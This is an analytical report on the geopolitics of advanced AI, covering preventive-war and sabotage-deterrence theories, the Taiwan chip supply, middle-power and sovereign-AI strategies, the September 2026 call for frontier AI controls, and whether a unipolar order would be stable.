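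Real governments can also wait for more evidence. Waiting is sensible if progress is gradual and visible, because they will still have time to act once they are sure. If AI could go from impressive to overwhelming in a few months, a government that waited for certainty might act too late.

### The case that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would also know that they had to stop it before it succeeded, because afterward they would be unable to.

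Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to consider a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would also want to keep the war limited. They do not think it would begin with an all-out nuclear strike, which would be as suicidal as letting the project finish. The hope of a limited war is the weakest part of their account, since the attacker would have to do enough damage to remove the American lead without provoking a response that made the attack pointless.

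They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide its progress. But a project of this size needs enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and a long supply chain, all of which a rival can watch.
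- Its rivals might think they could still win. But that requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

The third possibility describes the present fairly well. Chinese models are not far behind American ones, and Chinese companies can reasonably expect to keep learning from the leaders. As long as Beijing believes this, it has little reason to attack. Preventing espionage and copying could therefore make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If a rival can steal American research, racing gives the United States no lasting advantage, but if the rival can't steal it, the rival may attack. Strict security could also mean putting the project in a few guarded places, which would make it easier to destroy.

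They see two further dangers. A system strong enough to defeat the Chinese armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to Americans if they lost control of it. It could give a decisive advantage only if AI improved very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A race meant to protect democracy might also end it even if the system obeyed its operators, because those few people could use it to overpower the rest of the country.

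Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a government does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

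The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for a lone winner. Someone who expected the winner to control its superintelligence and dominate the world might replace the 2 with 15, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, and it would hold back only if it came to believe that the Chinese risk was below 10 percent. Their argument is therefore strong against people who are very confident in the power of superintelligence but worry little about controlling it or about how rivals will react. It won't persuade people who expect AI to bring only faster growth and better weapons, because they don't accept its assumptions.

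### Why a deliberate attack is unlikely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their framework in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025). It holds that the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders consider a conflict with the rival inevitable anyway.

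Powell's model covers most of this question, but it assumes that a stronger rival will take whatever it can, so it leaves out leaders' views on whether conflict is inevitable. Canada has lived for more than a century beside a country that could conquer it, and it does not plan its defenses around that possibility. A government that expected China or the United States to behave tolerably after winning the AI race would have much less reason to fight, even if its chance of winning a later war were close to zero.

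How fast AI spreads also matters. If AGI takes years to change armies and economies, the country behind has time to catch up and can hope to avoid a permanent disadvantage. According to Clark, the danger of war is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting first-mover advantage.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the only state with AGI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. Its chance of winning will fall by 40 points, the same as in the earlier example. But attacking now is worth 9 − c instead of 5 − c, so it would accept a cost of up to 8, twice as much as the state that is falling behind. It would also know that AGI is possible,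 because it has already built it.

The United States was in a similar position while it alone had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States let both countries build the bomb. States have bombed nuclear programs, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but their targets did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both do.

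Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons for doubt. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something as apparently harmless as training a computer program. An attack might not end the rival's program, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because nobody has experienced it.

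That last reason is getting weaker as AI makes discoveries in mathematics and speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. The other reasons do not depend on what leaders think of AI. American and Chinese nuclear weapons will deter even a leader who takes superintelligence very seriously, as long as he thinks the weapons still work.

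### What leaders believe

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about progress toward AGI matter more for predicting war than the true pace of that progress. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they may be wrong. A Chinese government that believed an AI could find all of its missiles might attack, even if no AI ever could. A real threat would not cause a preventive war if the country in danger failed to notice it.

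Mueller thinks the AI race will cause a war that would not otherwise have occurred only if AI gives some leader a motive to use force and that leader then decides that using force is a good idea. Most writing on the subject concentrates on the motive. Mueller points out that states often have motives to attack each other but rarely do, because what they would lose deters them. Desperation can overcome this restraint. In 1941, Japan's leaders started a war they had little chance of winning, because they thought the alternative was worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the AI race decisively.

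*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should react to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. The exercises did not test whether anyone would start a war, but they suggest that belief in a decisive lead makes people more willing to act in a hurry.

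Clark concludes from the RAND research that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also make them more likely to attack. He notes that most people would at first think it crazy to keep leaders in the dark. Doing so may also be impossible. Mueller observes that AI companies and their executives influence beliefs about AGI far more than the US government does, and that exaggeration helps them attract investment. Leaders in Beijing could therefore take claims meant for American investors as evidence of a threat.

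### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster race would shorten the uncertain period, provided governments could follow one another's progress, for instance through published test results and the size of data centers. AGI might then help keep the peace, because rival governments could use it to simulate a crisis and estimate how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

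Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers speed itself the danger. Haste leads companies to test their models for less time and will lead governments to hand more military decisions to machines. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that people cannot stop the fighting before it does great damage. He also fears that a state might attack because it expects a rival to neutralize its nuclear deterrent within weeks or months. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop the ideas, hotlines and habits that made deterrence fairly stable.

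The two also differ about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Events have been much closer to Brundage's forecast, although he expected AI to surpass people in mathematics somewhat earlier than it did.

Powell's distinction helps explain their disagreement. Kreps mostly describes a lack of information, which better forecasts and more openness could reduce. Brundage's fear of a preventive strike is mostly about a commitment problem, which more information does not solve and can even make worse. In the 1930s, Britain hoped limited concessions would satisfy Hitler. As it learned more about his aims, it became more confident that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war. If an American company published proof that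 its AI was improving ten times as fast as any Chinese system, Beijing would be less uncertain but much more alarmed.

Kreps's case also depends on whether companies and governments would remain open during a fast race. Anthropic's decision to keep much of METR's evidence from its rivals suggests they would not, and a faster race gives companies more reason to keep secrets. Brundage therefore seems right about a race between rivals who expect one winner. Kreps's argument would be stronger if the two countries expected to reach AGI at about the same time, since neither would have much to gain from striking first or hiding its progress.

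### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's AI could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain control over everyone else through AI, so none would try. The sabotage might begin with covert operations to spoil training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and think MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation.

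The idea has one clear advantage over preventive war, because a government that can slow its rival with a cyberattack does not have to choose between fighting and accepting defeat. But deterrence works only if each side knows which actions the other will punish and can detect those actions, and both conditions are much harder to meet with AI than with nuclear weapons.

A software improvement that doubles the pace of research can be much harder to detect than a missile launch. Only a few hundred employees may know about it, and often nobody outside the company has used its strongest models. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the speed-up there. A foreign intelligence service would usually have to decide whether to attack based on worse evidence.

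Even with perfect intelligence about its rival, a state would still have to decide when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND, argues that there is no obvious threshold. AI companies release better models every few months, and each improvement is so small that going to war over it would look absurd. Mueller notes that if a state announced a precise red line, its rival could safely go right up to it. A company might cross a vague line without knowing.

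The RAND essay also questions whether either country could carry out the threat. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets at home, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against a plan to destroy the rival's whole AI industry. A saboteur might need only to disrupt the few data centers training the most advanced model, though the company could then move the work elsewhere.

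Attackers may also expect to escape blame. A state might corrupt a training run, cause an electrical failure or arrange the death of an important researcher without leaving proof, though it could not bomb an American data center anonymously. Threats of retaliation do little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide will probably do less damage, so an attacker has less to gain from them. A company might also suspect China of sabotage when a training run fails for ordinary reasons.

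Retaliating in kind may not deter sabotage either. A country that is losing the race would gladly trade damage to its own weaker AI program for equal damage to the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse, which could turn sabotage into a war. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, let others see into their data centers, and build those centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a country that wanted to protect its data centers might build them near cities instead. Mueller mentions that putting a likely target near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more credible.

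MAIM is therefore more useful as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them safe. The threat of sabotage could discourage a single enormous, highly visible project, but it would do much less to stop several companies from gradually improving their models.

Game theory offers some support for the idea that states will sabotage one another, but none for the idea that sabotage will make them secure. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more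 intense and less stable.

The effect of repetition is unexpected, because players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheats. That works only if the game continues, and a state that expected a wonder weapon to end the contest would have less to fear from later punishment. Root finds better conditions for cooperation when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. By cooperation, he mainly means keeping dangerous AI from spreading further.

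Root reaches a different result from Katzke and Futerman largely because they begin with different payoffs. Another model from RAND makes the role of payoffs explicit by treating the decision to speed up AGI development as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Such models can show whether a government with certain beliefs ought to race or cooperate, but not which beliefs the US and Chinese governments hold.

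### Anger and overconfidence

All of these models assume that leaders attack because they fear future weakness. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, reviewed evidence from experiments and wargames, including her own, in a chapter of Hal Brands's collection *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). She concluded, however, that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence", as quoted in Alnajar's review of the book.

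Wargames are imperfect evidence. The players do not risk their own cities, so fear may restrain them less than it would restrain real leaders. Schneider's finding is also about preemption, which usually happens in a crisis, while a preventive attack could follow months of calm discussion. Katzke and Futerman cite another wargame, about a race to superintelligence, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But those players had less reason than a real government to doubt that superintelligence is possible, so the result mostly shows what could happen if everyone believed it was.

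If Schneider is right, the greatest risks differ somewhat from those the theory of preventive war suggests. A country that has just discovered a foreign attack on its most important laboratory may be more dangerous than one that is quietly falling behind. Sabotage would give leaders a reason to be angry, which is a serious problem for MAIM because the strategy relies on them to respond calmly. Overconfidence is more likely in the leading country. Its leaders might trust an AI system that predicted a quick victory, or assume that a rival with worse models could not hurt them. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about states that want to preserve a monopoly.

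Fear can still contribute to a war once a crisis has begun. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack, even if the worries were unjustified. Powell shows that this is the same commitment problem over a much shorter time. A state that could strike first but keeps talking weakens its position, because it gives its enemy the chance to strike first instead. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 percent chance if it is struck first. By Powell's formula, bargaining between patient states will break down if a war would destroy less than about a sixth of what they are fighting over. Hidden cyberattacks add to the danger, since two governments could both expect to win when one of them had already lost control of its networks.

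### Taiwan

The United States and China already have a dispute over Taiwan that could lead to war. Beijing claims the island as part of China, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Powell's work suggests why the chips matter. States sometimes bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Giving one up makes a state weaker in later bargaining. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting their terms and avoid war, but a sudden change is more dangerous. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, for example, fighting becomes certain only if a concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Few pieces of land would shift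 it that much, but someone who expects computing power to decide which country dominates the world might think that Taiwan would.

China would find it hard to capture Taiwan's chip industry intact. The factories depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might refuse to work for an occupying army, and fighting could easily wreck the factories themselves. China could more easily use a blockade to deny the chips to others. American companies buy most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, while the United States already forbids China to buy the best ones, so a blockade would probably damage American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese leader who feared losing the AI race might therefore see a benefit in a blockade that he would not have seen ten years ago. New chip factories in the United States would gradually reduce that benefit, but they might also make Americans less willing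 to fight for Taiwan.

AI could become a target even in a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons. Mueller notes that the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force it to make concessions. In peacetime, the best reason not to bomb a rival's data centers is that it would start a war. If American and Chinese forces were already fighting, only the fear of nuclear escalation would remain as a deterrent.

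## How are other states and companies responding?

Most governments cannot win the AI race or go to war to stop it, so they have to decide how far to rely on AI that the United States or China controls. They can lose access to that AI suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

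Washington lifted the order on June 30, on terms reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. They compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. That possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Duplicating frontier AI would cost much more, and the duplicate would be out of date within a year.

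### Five choices

The United Arab Emirates has joined the American side, a strategy that political scientists call bandwagoning. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has a framework agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt data center campus in the UAE. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost close to $200 billion. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Washington will also decide whether the campus receives new chips.

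Few if any American allies are balancing against the United States in the strict sense. The closest they come is building AI that nobody else can withhold from them. South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on frontier models in a program that starts in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about that much on AI every two days in 2026.

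India is avoiding a full commitment to either the United States or China. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as an opportunistic ally that sides with each on different issues, and expects both to press it to commit to their AI platforms. India supports its own models, such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages for use in health and education, and the UAE is financing a supercomputer there. But India has very little data center capacity for the amount of data it has, so it needs foreign investors, who may want it to choose between the two countries.

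The European Union is pooling resources through its InvestAI program, which aims to raise €200 billion, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the wider ambition as a "third pole" of AI power to counterbalance the United States and China. Five gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site owned by the American company SpaceXAI. Europe would also have to import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Smaller groups of countries have made smaller commitments. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), ministers promise to explore cooperation on computing and AI security but don't name a sum.

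A few countries control something the leaders need. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan produces about 90 percent of certain essential chipmaking chemicals, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Some Taiwanese policymakers call the industry a "silicon shield", because neither superpower would want the other to have it. TSMC has committed $165 billion to as many as six plants in Arizona, and each one reduces what Taiwan could withhold. But CFR expects the American share of leading-edge production to reach only about 28 percent by 2032, so Taiwan will keep its chokepoint for years. The Netherlands has mainly used ASML's monopoly to restrict sales to China, largely at Washington's request, which is closer to bandwagoning than to independent leverage.

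### Could most countries be left behind?

Four months before the order to Anthropic, *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) warned that middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom were on course to fall behind in AI and struggle to catch up. In earlier technological revolutions, countries that started late could catch up by adopting the new methods gradually. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect AI to be different because better models attract users, whose payments buy the computing power for still better models. The United States and China also employ 70 percent of the top AI researchers.

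A middle power could suffer most of AI's harms and enjoy few of its benefits. It will face job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not it has good AI of its own, and defending against them is harder without the best models. Its access to those models depends on politicians in Washington and Beijing. It cannot stockpile that access as it could oil or weapons, because every request to a frontier model runs on someone else's machines. A national data center that runs a foreign model helps for a while, but the model soon falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

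Winter-Levy and Leicht think a country can still escape if it keeps its access and finds something others will keep needing. ASML's position is strong because chipmakers constantly need its machines and expertise. A country that sells its data has much less to bargain with once the buyer has a copy. They also see an opportunity in robotics and advanced manufacturing, where the United States is short of capacity and might come to depend on South Korea, Japan and Germany.

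CFR is more optimistic, mainly because it thinks a country can gain from AI by using it well, wherever the models come from. Europe hopes to be a "smart second mover" in robotics, health care and industrial automation. In India, AI services could spread through the public system for digital identity and payments, which already reaches most of the population. The hope that supply chains would give such countries influence is older than the present race. The German Marshall Fund's *The Dawn of Pivotal Powers in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named India and Saudi Arabia as likely beneficiaries.

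A government can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which is the best answer to the claim that nobody can stockpile AI. These models have improved a lot. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On a harder test that involved writing attacks against 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

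Middle powers that keep Chinese models as insurance still depend on both superpowers. If American companies stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, the Chinese models may get worse. The Chinese government could also tell companies to stop publishing weights, and the US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights and the means to run them.

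Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that their argument depends on how much better the best AI is than the second best. Last year's model is often good enough to translate documents or schedule hospital beds, but it may not be good enough to defend a bank against an attacker who has this year's model.

How far behind a country falls depends largely on its budget. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The leaders' effective computing power therefore grows about tenfold a year (3.5 × 2.8), leaving aside cheaper chips. A country that knew the same methods and spent a tenth as much would be about one year behind. To stay one year behind, it would have to raise its spending 3.5-fold every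 year. If it kept its budget flat, it would be more than two and a half years behind after three years.

Both articles mostly concern fairly rich countries, and poorer ones are much worse off. According to World Bank figures quoted by CFR, high-income countries have 17 percent of the world's people but 87 percent of notable AI models and 77 percent of the capacity in shared commercial data centers, while low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of that capacity. CFR's examples of successful adoption, the UAE and Singapore, are among the richest countries in the world. The optimistic case is therefore convincing for perhaps twenty or thirty countries, but the title of *The AI Divide* fairly describes the present situation of most others.

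### Does "sovereign AI" make a country less dependent?

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. *Sovereign AI* (2025) separates control over data, computing power, models and the rules that govern them, a useful distinction because a country can control one without the others. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize, found that about 70 percent of national projects had a foreign partner, usually American. According to the index, a government that leaves an American cloud service for a national data center mostly moves its dependence to another layer of American technology.

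South Korea has one of the more serious projects. In 2025 it began a competition to develop a national model that performs about 95 percent as well as the world's leading models.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What a foreign cut-off would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them, with Korean memory | Stop expansion; existing chips keep running |
| Data centers | Korean companies, such as Naver Cloud | Little at first |
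| Training data | Largely Korean for specialized models | Little |
| Model | Korean teams, training from scratch | Nothing immediate |
| Everyday use | Korean or foreign models, as each customer prefers | Immediate loss for anyone using a foreign model |

Chips are Korea's weakest layer. The Korean government is supplying the three remaining teams with about 1,000 graphics chips for the second half of 2026, at a rental cost that officials put at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). Even if each team gets 1,000, Colossus 2 has 550 times as many chips as each team. Korea has some leverage because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-speed memory that Nvidia's chips need.

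South Korean officials dropped Naver Cloud, once a favorite, from the country's sovereign AI project because it had built its entry by fine-tuning foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. In September 2026, however, they chose a group led by the same company to build a sovereign model for cybersecurity. The group has 830 terabytes of data from Korean companies and infrastructure operators and about 4,500 Nvidia chips, nearly all of them Naver's, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

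The hardest part may be getting people to use the national model. Officials now admit that the frontier has moved too fast for the original target, particularly since Anthropic's Mythos. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants the models to approach the open-weight ones used around the world, which Korea could download for free. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public agencies to abandon the national model if the new frontier program produces a better one. For the same reason, many will prefer a better American model, so the next cut-off in access would hurt them even though a Korean model existed.

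Sovereign AI considerably reduces the danger of suddenly losing access to AI. The June order took effect within hours, but it could not have stopped a Korean model running on Nvidia chips in a Korean data center. Under a chip embargo, that model would keep working for years while slowly falling behind. For a hospital or a power grid, gradual decline is much better than sudden loss. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can get secure facilities to run existing models for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas training a single frontier model will soon cost more than a billion. Most countries would do better to buy the facilities than to try to become a third AI superpower.

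### The September call for safeguards

Countries that cannot build frontier AI can still try to write rules for it. On September 21, 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. By the next day, the number of countries had reached 21 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

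They want companies to submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to agree on standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as a demand for binding measures, but the appeal is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations.

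The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the declaration, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and neither did India. Japan and South Korea were also missing from the original list of signatories. In his UN speech the next day, Trump refused to accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, Khaama Press reported. Britain and France probably stayed out less on principle than because they wanted to lead their own initiatives, as ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to pursue standards through the G20 in 2027. France called a Security Council meeting on AI for September 23, and on November 9 President Macron announced another joint text, this time with seven companies, including Anthropic,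 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. His office gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Macron also told the UN that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The middle powers therefore agree that they are too dependent, but they are dividing their influence among several forums. They also left their best leverage out of the appeal, which the Netherlands signed without making sales of ASML's machines conditional on any of its demands. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks Europe is overlooking another source of leverage. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not the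 technology, and that a treaty would take years, while the EU could already fine companies billions under existing law.

### Are AI companies powers in their own right?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed governments at the Security Council meeting on what to do about AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards and secure channels for sharing information about threats, and that Amodei asked for an agreement never to use AI to develop biological weapons.

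AI companies control several things that states want: the best models, much of the hardware, and the people who know how to build the next generation. They also decide who may use the models. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity and technology companies, so a private firm chose which organizations would be first to use the model to find flaws in software.

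A company's interests can also conflict with its government's. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. American labs also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they lose money and trust whenever Washington cuts off foreign customers.

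The June order showed that the government prevails in a direct confrontation with an AI company. Anthropic said publicly that a narrow flaw in its safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it complied. To get the order lifted, it agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model only to approved partners, although Altman disliked the idea of officials picking his customers. Neither company waited for a court to rule on the government's legal basis, which was perhaps open to challenge. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

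AI companies are therefore not poles. They have no territory or armed forces, and their own government can close their foreign business in an afternoon. But a government can forbid a release more easily than it can order a breakthrough, and in June the US government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. These limits give the companies bargaining power at home. Other states can rely on a company's promise of access only as long as its government is willing to allow it.

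### Several centers of power, or dependence on more suppliers?

Some of these responses strengthen the leader. The UAE is funding data centers on American terms, and TSMC's plants in Arizona reduce America's dependence on Taiwan. Others, such as hedging and open-weight models, limit the leader's power by keeping customers from relying on a single superpower. National models and pooled data centers give a country a fallback. None of these responses will soon put a third country at the frontier, so for now they mostly spread dependence over more suppliers and more layers of the AI supply chain.

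A state that can buy AI from two superpowers, and can run its hospitals and ministries for a few years without either, is much harder to coerce than one that could lose access in 90 minutes. It can keep its own foreign policy, which is most of what advocates of a multipolar world want.

Only the chokepoints in the chip supply chain could stop a leader from pulling away. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could seriously delay either superpower by withholding machines, chips and chemicals, especially if they acted together. But all three rely on American military protection, so they would find it much easier to do this to China than to the United States. If AI improves gradually, last year's models will remain good enough for most purposes and the chokepoints will last. In an intelligence explosion, a model kept as a fallback could be nearly useless within months, and the leader's AI might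 eventually design machines to replace those made by the Dutch company ASML.

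## Would a unipolar order be stable?

If these defenses failed and one country pulled far ahead in AI, its dominance might not last, or it might last and bring constant wars. Scholars have used "stability" to mean both how long an order lasts and how peaceful it is. An order can last without being peaceful, as the Cold War order did for more than forty years, through wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. There is little evidence about unipolarity, because the modern state system has had only one unipolar order, the American one after 1991, and it did not rest on AI.

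### Why other states resist a dominant power

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, considered unipolarity the least durable international arrangement. His *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives two reasons. Dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. And even if one acts with restraint, weaker states cannot know how it will behave later and have no higher authority to protect them. They therefore arm themselves or form alliances, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

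Waltz also thought that a state without a serious rival would act less predictably. The Soviet threat had kept American policy fairly constant, so allies knew what to expect. Once that threat was gone, Washington could act abroad or not, as it liked. He gave the example of Bosnia, where the United States did little about the killing until Senator Bob Dole moved to make it an issue in a presidential election.

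This theory has to explain why no great coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Waltz answers that earlier great wars left several great powers, which could quickly regroup against the strongest. The Cold War left only one, so new powers had to grow first. In 2000 he expected China and Japan to do so, and he thought a country with a great power's economy could not refuse the role for long. He was right about China but so far wrong about Japan. His theory predicts that a balance will return but not when, which makes it hard to refute.

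He thought two powers were easier to manage than several. In a bipolar world, each superpower has one main rival to watch and relies mostly on its own forces. Five great powers form ten pairs, and each power must estimate the strength of four others and guess which alliances would hold in a war. On this view, an AI lead large enough to end the rivalry between the United States and China would replace a fairly manageable system with a short-lived one.

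### Why a very large lead might keep the peace

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American order was both durable and peaceful. Balancing against the strongest state is expensive and provokes its hostility. Governments will accept this if they have some chance of success, but a large enough lead leaves them none. They then stop competing for first place, which removes one of the main causes of great-power war.

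Wohlforth also expected the leader to keep the peace among the others. It has the means to settle their disputes, and it benefits from preventing expensive rivalries. Few governments would start a war that the leader opposed, since everyone would know which side would win. He thought the main danger was American withdrawal from world affairs.

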